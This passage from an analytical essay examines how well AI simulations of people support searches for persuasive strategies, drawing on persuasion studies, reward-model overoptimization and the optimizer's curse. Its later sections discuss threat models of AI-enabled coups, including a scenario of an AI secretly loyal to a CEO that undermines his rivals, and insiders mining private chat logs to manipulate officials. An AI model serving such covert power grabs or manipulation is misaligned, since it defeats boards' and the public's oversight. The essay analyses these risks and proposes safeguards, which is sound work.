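| 1,000 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Ten times as many runs of the same 100 candidates would raise the gain only from 1.03 to 1.11. Halving the shared error would raise the gain to 1.47 without more computation, but that requires better information about the target or a better model.

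In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) similarly divide the error of a simulated experiment into "approximation error", which comes from the model and the personas, and "subsampling error", which comes from running too few simulated customers. Adding simulated customers reduces only the subsampling error.

Hut and Masoero also show how large the approximation error can be. They simulated 67 past marketing experiments using 1,000 simulated customers for each, every one modelled on a real participant. The simulated effects were far too large, with an average error several times the typical real effect. The simulation got the direction right in 70% of cases, but always predicting a positive effect would have been right in 57%, and the simulation's general tendency to predict positive effects could account for some of its success. The real experiments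 were also so noisy that repeating one would have reproduced its direction only about 69% of the time, so the benchmark provided little evidence about whether the simulation could predict the results of individual tests.

Simulated readers can share an error as specific as overrating headlines with question marks. In the Upworthy tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one. Jung and An found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tended to choose the questions when they asked it which headline a reader would click. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction but less than half the size of the effect. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" attracted more than four times the click rate of "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", and both models chose the Batman headline. The researchers picked this pair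 to illustrate the mistake, so it isn't typical. A search that used Qwen3-8B as its simulated reader would tend to fill its shortlist with questions, and more runs would only make that result look more certain.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when a simulation isn't biased in favour of any type of strategy, the strategy that wins a search will usually do worse in reality than the simulation predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that the option with the highest estimated value is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Suppose three strategies are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

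The winning candidate's real advantage can be much smaller than its simulated one. In the example with a shared error of 2, if the software runs each of 100 candidates once, the winner's simulated score is on average 9.4 above the mean, but its expected real advantage is 0.67. Both figures are in units of the standard deviation of the real effects.

Testing the winner again with fresh runs removes only some of the error in its score. The new runs don't share the luck that made the candidate win, so its average score falls from 9.4 to about 3.4. Four-fifths of the remaining 3.4 is error that every run shares, but the user may believe all of it is real.

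The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ a lot, a pattern Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of the paper's numbers. The best option then tends to rank first on its merits. The disappointment is greatest when drafts are nearly identical, because errors then determine most of the ranking.

*The Optimizer's Curse* proposes a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation by an amount that depends on its uncertainty. If the average candidate's effect is zero,

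corrected estimate = estimated effect × Var(real effects) ÷ (Var(real effects) + Var(error))

For the winner above, the corrected estimate is 9.4 × 1/14 ≈ 0.67, which is correct on average. When every candidate has the same uncertainty, the correction changes the expected gain but not the choice. It can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a conventional opening scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and a strange one scores 6 with an error variance of 9. The corrected estimates are 4 × 1/2 = 2 and 6 × 1/10 = 0.6, so the conventional opening is better. To make this correction, the user has to know the error variance, and for a single official there may be no real outcomes from which to estimate it.

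A company testing advertisements on real customers has more ways to correct its estimate of the winner's value. One is cross-fitting, in which the company picks the winner using part of the data and estimates its value using the rest. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate worked best when they differed a lot.

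### When more searching makes things worse

In practice, a longer search can do harm because it also finds unusual strategies that the simulation scores very highly but the real target would hate. The gain formula leaves out this effect, so under the formula a longer search always helps a little.

Suppose one candidate in every thousand contains a trick, such as a claim that the director has already agreed to the plan. The simulated director accepts the claim and the candidate scores 5, but the real director would be annoyed, so the candidate's real score is −2. The other candidates follow the formula with r = 0.6. A search through ten candidates will probably miss the trick, and its expected gain is 0.89. With 100 candidates, the expected gain rises to 1.17. With 1,000, the search finds the trick 63% of the time, and the expected gain falls to −0.55. With 10,000, it almost always finds the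 trick, and the expected gain is −2.

Revising the best candidates makes this more likely. Once a trick wins a round, the model writes variations on it, and after several rounds most of the candidates may contain it.

The same problem occurs in chatbot training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score highly on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that optimizing too much against such a model eventually makes the true results worse. This happened both when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of n replies and when they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning. To measure the true results cheaply, they used a separate, fixed reward model in place of human judges.

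One equation for the true score is

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the search has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on things like the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The score rises until log d = α/β − 1 and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same equation also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't remove the problem.

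Later work relates the safe amount of searching to the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among independent draws from a bell curve with the help of M comparisons, each recording which of two options people prefer. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the options' real values, K measures how strongly the search favours some options over others, and p is the share of all options that are relevant to the request. When a search picks the best of N, K grows roughly with log N. Past the point where K exceeds the second term, only more human data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 38%.

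In their experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the results closely fitted the predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern. The limit doesn't apply directly to a simulated director, because the theory assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about which options are good, and a language model already contains a good deal of information about people. But it suggests why a search about one person reaches its limit early, since people may have seen her choose between two comparable proposals only a handful of times.

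### Messages chosen by a model and tried on people

The largest test of selection on real people found modest gains. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's.

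For some conversations, the researchers added a selection step. They had trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This is a small search against a learned model of human response.

Selection added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models already extensively trained by their developers, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the average gain was only 0.6 points, and one of the two studies found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves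 less to choose from. In the gain formula, this would mean a smaller standard deviation in the candidates' real effects.

Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. This much simpler change gained about as much as selection did in the open models. The selection step compared replies written under the same instruction, so it could not find a better instruction. Searching over whole strategies might gain more than searching over wordings.

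Personal information contributed little. The researchers tried giving the persuading model each participant's initial view and reasons, training it on personal data, and training the selecting model on personal data. None of these added more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.4 points. For this kind of conversation, most of the search's benefit came from predicting what persuades people in general.

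Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims made by the open models by 2.2 percentage points. The score measured only changes of opinion, so it did not penalize false claims. False claims did not hurt the persuader in a survey, but a director who checks a figure and finds it wrong may reject the whole proposal.

The study also used cross-fitting, a good defence against the optimizer's curse, to estimate the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training. The estimate was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination.

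Other studies used real reactions but didn't send the chosen messages to anyone new. Han and colleagues took the 5 to 25 messages about smoking that the simulations predicted would score best and looked up people's existing ratings of them. The chosen messages had higher average ratings than random ones, and came within half a point of the best possible selection on a five-point scale. The ratings measured how helpful the messages seemed, so they don't show whether anyone smoked less.

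Jung and An measured behaviour instead, using 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click rates clearly differed. When they simply asked the models to pick the winner, Qwen3-8B was right 53.7% of the time and Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier tests, Qwen3-8B reached 86.5%, and even a version with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%. Training on records of how an audience behaved therefore helped more than using a far more capable model. But such training barely improved predictions of how long people would watch a video, probably because the text the models received contained little information about that.

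Companies that run their own platforms can test selected messages on a live audience. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta employees built a reward model, used it to train a language model that writes advertisements, and A/B tested the result. All of these studies could use reactions from hundreds of people or more.

### Strategies that work on many simulations

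A user without such an audience can look for a strategy that does well against many different simulations. For example, the user could simulate the director with several models, varying her persona and the guesses about what she privately wants, and keep only the openings that work on nearly every version. A trick that exploits a quirk of one model will probably fail on the others. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining several reward models, or scoring options pessimistically, reduced over-optimization.

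The approach removes only the errors the simulations don't share. In the earlier example, the variance of the shared error was 4. Suppose half of it is specific to one model and half is common to all language models. With plenty of runs, one model gives r = 0.45, five give 0.54, and an unlimited number give 0.58. This is an improvement, but the common half remains, and earlier tests suggest it could be large. People simulated with different developers' models tend to be too reasonable, and in many settings too agreeable, so an opening that relies on the director being reasonable may work in every simulation and still fail with the real director.

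Varying the facts can be more useful than varying the model. Suppose a buyer can pay up to $105 per unit, must make a single offer, and thinks the supplier's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $85, $91 or $97. All three simulated suppliers would accept $97, which is $8 below her limit. Two would accept $91, which is $14 below her limit and saves her $9.33 on average if a failed offer counts as zero. The $91 offer is better on average but the $97 offer is safer, so the choice depends on how much she needs the deal. If she had searched against only the simulated supplier with a limit of $85, she would have settled on an offer of $85, which saves only $6.67 on average across the three.

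Robust strategies also tend to be conventional. An opening that works on every plausible version of the director will probably be clear, honest about costs and relevant to her job, and a sensible colleague would have recommended it without a search.

### Correcting the search with real reactions

Real reactions can correct errors that all the simulations share. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found that a language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in the Upworthy data, and that adjusting them to match human outcomes closed the gap. Hut and Masoero adjusted their simulated customers using real customers' behaviour from before each experiment, which cut the squared error in 16 experiments by a factor of about 77. Both corrections mainly fix the size of the predicted effects rather than their ranking.

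Testing a few candidates on real people directly improves the ranking. Suppose a campaign uses a simulation with r = 0.2 to cut 10,000 messages to the best ten, then tests those ten on enough voters to measure their effects accurately. The ten finalists are on average about 0.67 standard deviations better than a random message, and the one that does best in the real test is about 2.2 better. Picking the simulation's top-ranked message without a real test would have gained 0.77, and testing ten random messages would have gained 1.54. Most of the benefit comes from the real test, and the simulation adds a moderate amount.

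Persson and colleagues point out that researchers can partly check the assumptions behind a correction against past data, but cannot verify the result for a new intervention without human outcomes. A merger proposal that no board has seen is a new intervention.

### One attempt on a target who adapts

Someone who wants a regulator's approval may get only one meeting, so they can't test ten finalists. The result also depends more on luck. With r = 0.2 and 10,000 candidates, the chosen opening is worse than the average candidate about 22% of the time. A company that repeats the procedure for a hundred products will still get close to the expected gain overall, but someone with one meeting can't average out bad luck. A failed opening may also lose them the regulator's goodwill.

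If there is a second meeting, the first provides only a little feedback for it. A refusal doesn't show whether the cause was the argument, the timing or something the regulator heard that morning. By the second meeting, she also knows the proposal, has probably discussed it with her staff, and may have prepared objections, so a simulation that matched her before the first meeting may no longer do so.

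Targets can also learn that people are rehearsing against them. If every team at a company tests its slides on the same model of the chief executive, he will hear the same arguments every week and may start to discount them. The search assumes that the target's reactions stay fixed. Testing across many simulations doesn't solve this unless the target recognises the tactic in some of them, and nobody has data on how a particular chief executive would react once he recognised it.

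The user can also adapt within a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the selection step chose each reply after the participant's latest message, so it didn't depend on predicting the whole exchange. A negotiator who works by email could likewise run a new search after every message. In a face-to-face meeting there is no time for that, so the user would have to prepare responses to several likely reactions in advance. The simulation then only has to include the real reaction among the possibilities, which is easier than predicting which one will occur, but the user still relies on it to choose the response.

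## What an insider at an AI company could gain

An insider is someone at an AI company with privileged access to its models, computing power or data. They could build the same simulations as anyone else, but with a newer model and many more runs. Nobody seems to have tested whether this gives more influence over real people, so for now any estimate has to rely on evidence about each advantage separately.

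### The argument about exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They expect fewer people to have access to the best systems, because rising costs and faster progress could leave only a few leading developers, or one, and executives there could keep the strongest models to themselves. An executive might demand unmonitored access, arguing that it makes them more productive, and might direct extra computing power to their own projects. That executive would then have much better advice than everyone else on which alliances to form, which deals to make and which positions to take.

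The argument applies to future systems that surpass top human experts in strategy and persuasion, which the three researchers describe as far beyond the AI of April 2025. They are also unsure how large the advantage would be. Adding people seems to help less in politics than in technology research, so it is harder to picture what a huge AI workforce would achieve in politics.

In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a leader who controlled powerful AI and denied it to opponents could gain a big strategic advantage over them. Recent studies had convinced him that AI might be very good at persuasion. He thought current training did less for strategic planning, because a model would need to learn it by acting in a complicated political system and seeing what happened, whereas in coding and mathematics it gets automatic feedback. Asked whether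 a head of state could seize power through exclusive access to powerful AI alone, without loyal AI systems throughout the government and military, he called it "a lot less clear".

Forethought's argument doesn't include simulating opponents. Its closest suggestion, meant as a safeguard, is that an AI system could predict how a committee would interpret an unclear rule and act accordingly. The link to rehearsal is therefore an inference: an adviser that recommends a deal has to predict how the other side will respond, and simulating the other side is one way to do that. People in online discussions have also made this link, reasoning that anyone who could simulate a person accurately could try arguments until one worked, though the evidence so far suggests that accurate simulation is the hard part.

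Commenters debated a similar point under *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario developed with the AI Futures Project. In it, an AI system secretly loyal to a chief executive writes his speeches, promotes favourable stories about him and undermines his rivals. One commenter accepted that AI can "nudge large categories of people" but saw no evidence that it can persuade individuals to do distinct things. The scenario's author replied that an AI system only as good as the best human politicians might still succeed if it knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on them all. That would require knowledge of individuals that current simulations mostly lack.

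### Which advantages would help

An unreleased model would probably raise a simulation's fidelity only slightly. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies use models internally for months before releasing them. In Park and colleagues' study, a model about two years newer raised survey accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, so a six-month lead should add less than that. The advantage could grow much larger if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, as Forethought expects, and today's comparisons between models would then be a poor guide.

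A stronger model might help an insider more by proposing better strategies than by playing the target. Even without a simulation, the insider could use it to find a competition rule that a merger plan doesn't account for, or a compromise that nobody had considered.

More computing power allows a wider and faster search but does little to make the simulation more accurate. Searching a million candidates gains only 50% more than searching a thousand, according to the gain formula. Raising the simulation's correlation with reality from 0.2 to 0.3 would give the same improvement.

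Outsiders can also afford large searches. At ten cents per rollout, ten thousand rollouts cost $1,000 and a million cost $100,000, which a large company or a government could pay. The insider's speed may matter more than the savings, for example when each message in an email negotiation needs a reply within minutes.

Fewer refusals would also mostly widen the search. Employees of AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, according to Forethought. But the staff at Uber and Circle didn't need one to simulate their chief executives. A helpful-only model would mainly add strategies that a public chatbot might refuse to suggest, such as threats and false claims. These are risky candidates for a search, because a simulated director may accept a false claim that the real one would check. A helpful-only model is still trained to be helpful, so it may be as agreeable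 an opponent as the public version.

Access to private messages and meeting records is the advantage most likely to make a simulation more accurate. People's earlier answers to a question predicted their later answers to the same question far better than a model with a general persona did. Board minutes that record what a director said about the last data centre could similarly help predict her view of the next one. However, executives at any company can read their own board's minutes, so this advantage isn't specific to AI companies.

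An AI company may also have its users' conversations with its chatbot. If an official or her staff use it to draft speeches or prepare for meetings, those conversations could reveal views she has never stated in public. Reading them to work out how to influence her would seriously breach her privacy and probably break the company's own rules. Mehri and colleagues worked with such conversations but didn't show that this data helps predict decisions. An insider who found the official's private opinion of a bill in the conversations also wouldn't need a simulation.

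Secrecy keeps the target from preparing a response or discounting arguments that she knows someone has rehearsed. It doesn't make the simulation more accurate or widen the search for strategies, and it rules out help from colleagues who know the target and might notice that the simulation is wrong. Outsiders can also rehearse in secret by running an open-weight model on their own computers, while an insider who uses the company's systems may leave records there.

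### Compared with someone who knows the target

A simulation is useful only if it improves on what the insider would have done without it. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* similarly asked what AI systems would convince people of that ordinary human advisers would not.

The best-known comparison of how well computers and acquaintances judge someone's personality is from 2015, before modern language models. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell predicted people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own answers, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. Ten likes were enough to beat an average work colleague, and about 300 were enough to beat an average spouse.

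If the scores follow bell curves, these correlations mean that the computer would rank two random people correctly about 69% of the time, slightly more often than a friend, at about 66%. The computer had also learned from the likes and questionnaires of tens of thousands of other people. An insider has no comparable data on directors who have already considered the same proposal.

The result for colleagues suggests that executives may know their directors less well than they think. But personality is only loosely related to how someone will vote on a merger, and colleagues see each other's decisions at work more often than their private habits. A company could run a more relevant test by having a colleague and a simulation each predict a director's next twenty votes.

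Even a simulation that does better than chance may not be worth following. Suppose an executive must choose between two arguments, A and B, for a director. Her own judgment favours A and is right 65% of the time. A simulation that is right 60% of the time favours B. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is the better argument is

0.65 × 0.40 ÷ (0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60) ≈ 0.55

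She should still choose A. If she was going to choose A whatever the simulation predicted, it has not improved her decision. If she had relied on it instead of her own judgment, she would have been right 60% of the time instead of 65%.

The simulation becomes useful if she knows when she is guessing. Suppose her 65% accuracy is an average of 80% for directors she knows well and 50% for an equal number she hardly knows. If she follows the simulation only for the second group, and it is right about them 60% of the time, her average rises to 70%. But she may also have the least material about those directors, so the simulation may do worse than 60% on them.

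### An executive who needs one more vote

Suppose an executive at an AI company wants her board to approve a $10 billion data centre. She needs four of the seven votes. Three directors support the plan, two oppose it, and the other two, an investor and a former regulator, are undecided. She has an unreleased model, plenty of computing power and the minutes of past meetings.

| Step | What rehearsal could improve | What the model may not know |
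|---|---|---|
| Writing the proposal | Missing figures and unclear passages | Whether the power company will deliver on time |
| Preparing for questions | A list of likely objections | A concern that a director has told only the chair |
| Persuading the investor | Possible arguments and their wording | His fund needs cash next year |
| Persuading the former regulator | Possible safety commitments | She usually follows the chair on large projects |
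| Forecasting the vote | A rough estimate | Promises that directors have made to one another |
| Answering in the meeting | Practice at explaining the plan | An amendment that someone proposes on the day |

Rehearsal is most likely to help with the first two steps, where the executive can check the model's output. But an ordinary public model could probably find many of the same gaps in the proposal.

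The investor is harder. The simulation infers from his speeches that he cares about growth, so the search produces hundreds of versions of an argument about growth. Suppose this argument would win his vote 70% of the time if his fund has enough cash, but only 10% of the time if it doesn't. An offer to pay for the data centre in stages would win his vote 50% of the time if the fund has enough cash and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The executive thinks there is a 25% chance the fund is short of cash.

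Without further information, her best choice is the growth argument, which has a 55% chance of success, compared with 52.5% for staged payments. If she asks him about the fund first and he answers honestly, she can choose the right argument in either case, and her chance rises to 67.5%. That gain of 12.5 points is about three times what she would gain by searching through ten thousand openings, assuming a correlation of 0.2 and effects that typically differ by 5 points between openings.

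The simulation could still help her find the right question. She could have the model list twenty reasons why an investor might reject the plan, and a shortage of cash might well be among them. She can't learn from the model which reason applies, but she can ask the investor before the vote.

The former regulator's vote may depend on the chair's. If so, the executive should focus on the chair, and improving the wording of the safety commitments won't matter much. If the two have voted together for years, private records such as minutes might reveal the pattern, but reading the votes in order would too.

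### Rivals, allies and mistakes

People can also rehearse with AI without working at an AI company. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 war game with NATO defence attachés, which tested whether an AI system could credibly act as a state in an Arctic crisis. In *Snow Globe* (2025), published by the CIA, a team paired six human players with AI agents that each had a set temperament. McKinsey's *How AI is transforming strategy development* recommends that companies use AI to simulate competitors' moves and stakeholders' reactions. A marketing guide by Abbababa (2025) claims that chief executives build AI profiles of each board member, but it is an advertisement, not evidence that many do.

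An insider's advantage in a contest depends on the difference between her gain and her opponent's. Suppose an executive and her main opponent each search ten thousand arguments, and the arguments' effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If her simulation correlates with reality at 0.3 and his at 0.2, she gains about 5.8 points and he gains about 3.9. If the gains offset each other, her net advantage is about 2 points. This is why Davidson's argument depends on denying opponents similar AI, and why the scenario about the chief executive assumes that one company has a commanding lead.

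Directors also talk to one another. If the executive tells the investor that the data centre will mainly serve paying customers and tells the former regulator that it will mainly serve safety research, she may lose both votes when they discuss what she told them. Seven directors form 21 pairs. If each pair independently has a 20% chance of discussing the proposal before the vote, the chance that at least one pair does is 1 − 0.8²¹, or about 99%. A strategy that needs every director to hear something different is therefore fragile, even if each message persuades the simulation of the director it was written for.

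Consultation protects people only if they trust one another enough to speak openly. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a tactic from past military coups, in which the plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone has already agreed. Each officer sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others support the coup. Simulating each officer separately, even accurately, could miss this effect, because each officer's choice depends on what they believe about the others.

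A confident but wrong forecast can leave the insider worse off than no forecast. Suppose a simulation gives the data centre a 97% chance of approval. The executive skips a month of private conversations, which by that estimate could add at most 3 percentage points, and calls the vote at once. But the true chance is 75%, and the conversations would have raised it to 85%. If the board rejects the plan, she may find it harder to bring back. A more impressive model may make this mistake more likely, because its simulated directors will be more articulate even if they are no more accurate.

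*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* disputes the view that politics works like a mostly efficient market, where people adapt and push back against anyone who gains an edge. Its author doesn't expect existing political systems to withstand superintelligence, but has become more sceptical that AI will soon be superhuman at persuasion, partly because evolution has long favoured people who could persuade others.

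The best reason to take small advantages seriously is that they can add up. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation could multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than ten, and thought the original odds were too low for even a tenfold increase to make success likely. How much small advantages matter depends heavily on the starting odds. Suppose a plan needs thirty separate approvals. If rehearsal raises the chance of each from 50% to 54%, the plan becomes ten times as likely to succeed, but its chance is still only about one in a hundred million. If rehearsal instead raises each chance from 90% to 92%, the plan's chance of success doubles from about 4% to 8%.

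So people who already get their way most of the time, as many senior executives do, would gain the most from a small improvement. The calculation assumes that the approvals are independent and that nobody reacts to earlier ones. In practice, opponents would probably notice a long run of successes and begin to organise.

### Sharing access, setting rules and keeping records

Forethought recommends making AI systems with strong strategic abilities public wherever possible. If a company keeps one private, the researchers want trusted people outside the leadership to have the same access as its executives, including the company's board, many of its employees, auditors, regulators, and legislators from several parties. They think sharing these abilities would usually do little harm, except possibly in the case of extremely powerful persuasion.

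For the data centre vote, shared access would let directors use the same model to look for weaknesses in the proposal. This is a good defence, partly because directors can check a figure without simulating anyone. But it would not give them the executive's private records or her computing power. Forethought says that rules against misuse are also important where a few people control the computing power needed for the best results. On present evidence, private records matter more than computing power to a simulation's fidelity, so limits on who may read messages and users' conversations could be at least as useful as sharing the model.

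Forethought also proposes that AI systems in private organisations should refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. Such attempts are hard to recognise because a single rollout could look the same as ordinary preparation. Most boards would welcome an executive rehearsing with a model that plays a sceptical director, but an executive could also use the model to weaken the board's oversight, by searching for the wording that makes directors least likely to ask about a failed safety test.

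The researchers acknowledge that some misuse resembles legal activities such as lobbying and may become visible only over many sessions. They therefore want companies to keep records of internal use and review them later alongside each person's role. Such reviews suit automated searches, which leave thousands of transcripts and need a scoring rule. That rule may be the most revealing part, because counting how many objections a proposal answers suggests preparation, while counting how rarely a director mentions safety suggests a worse purpose.

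Records are less effective against someone who rehearses by hand. By the gain formula, choosing the best of ten openings provides 40% of the gain from choosing the best of ten thousand, and ten role-plays with a chatbot would hardly stand out in the records. But anyone with a public chatbot can do the same, so this gives an insider little advantage over outsiders.

Outside oversight matters because the person under review may control the company's own reviewers. Forethought calls for security measures that hold even against the most senior executives, saved transcripts that several trusted parties can read, and outside experts who know how the company uses its computing power. A chief executive could try to remove these measures, but that would be harder if contracts or laws required them.

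According to Forethought, AI companies in April 2025 trained models to refuse harmful requests and monitored their use, but no rule required them to disclose what their internal models could do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. An executive's rehearsals against a simulated board would fall well outside that definition, so it would mainly be up to the company and the board itself to notice them.
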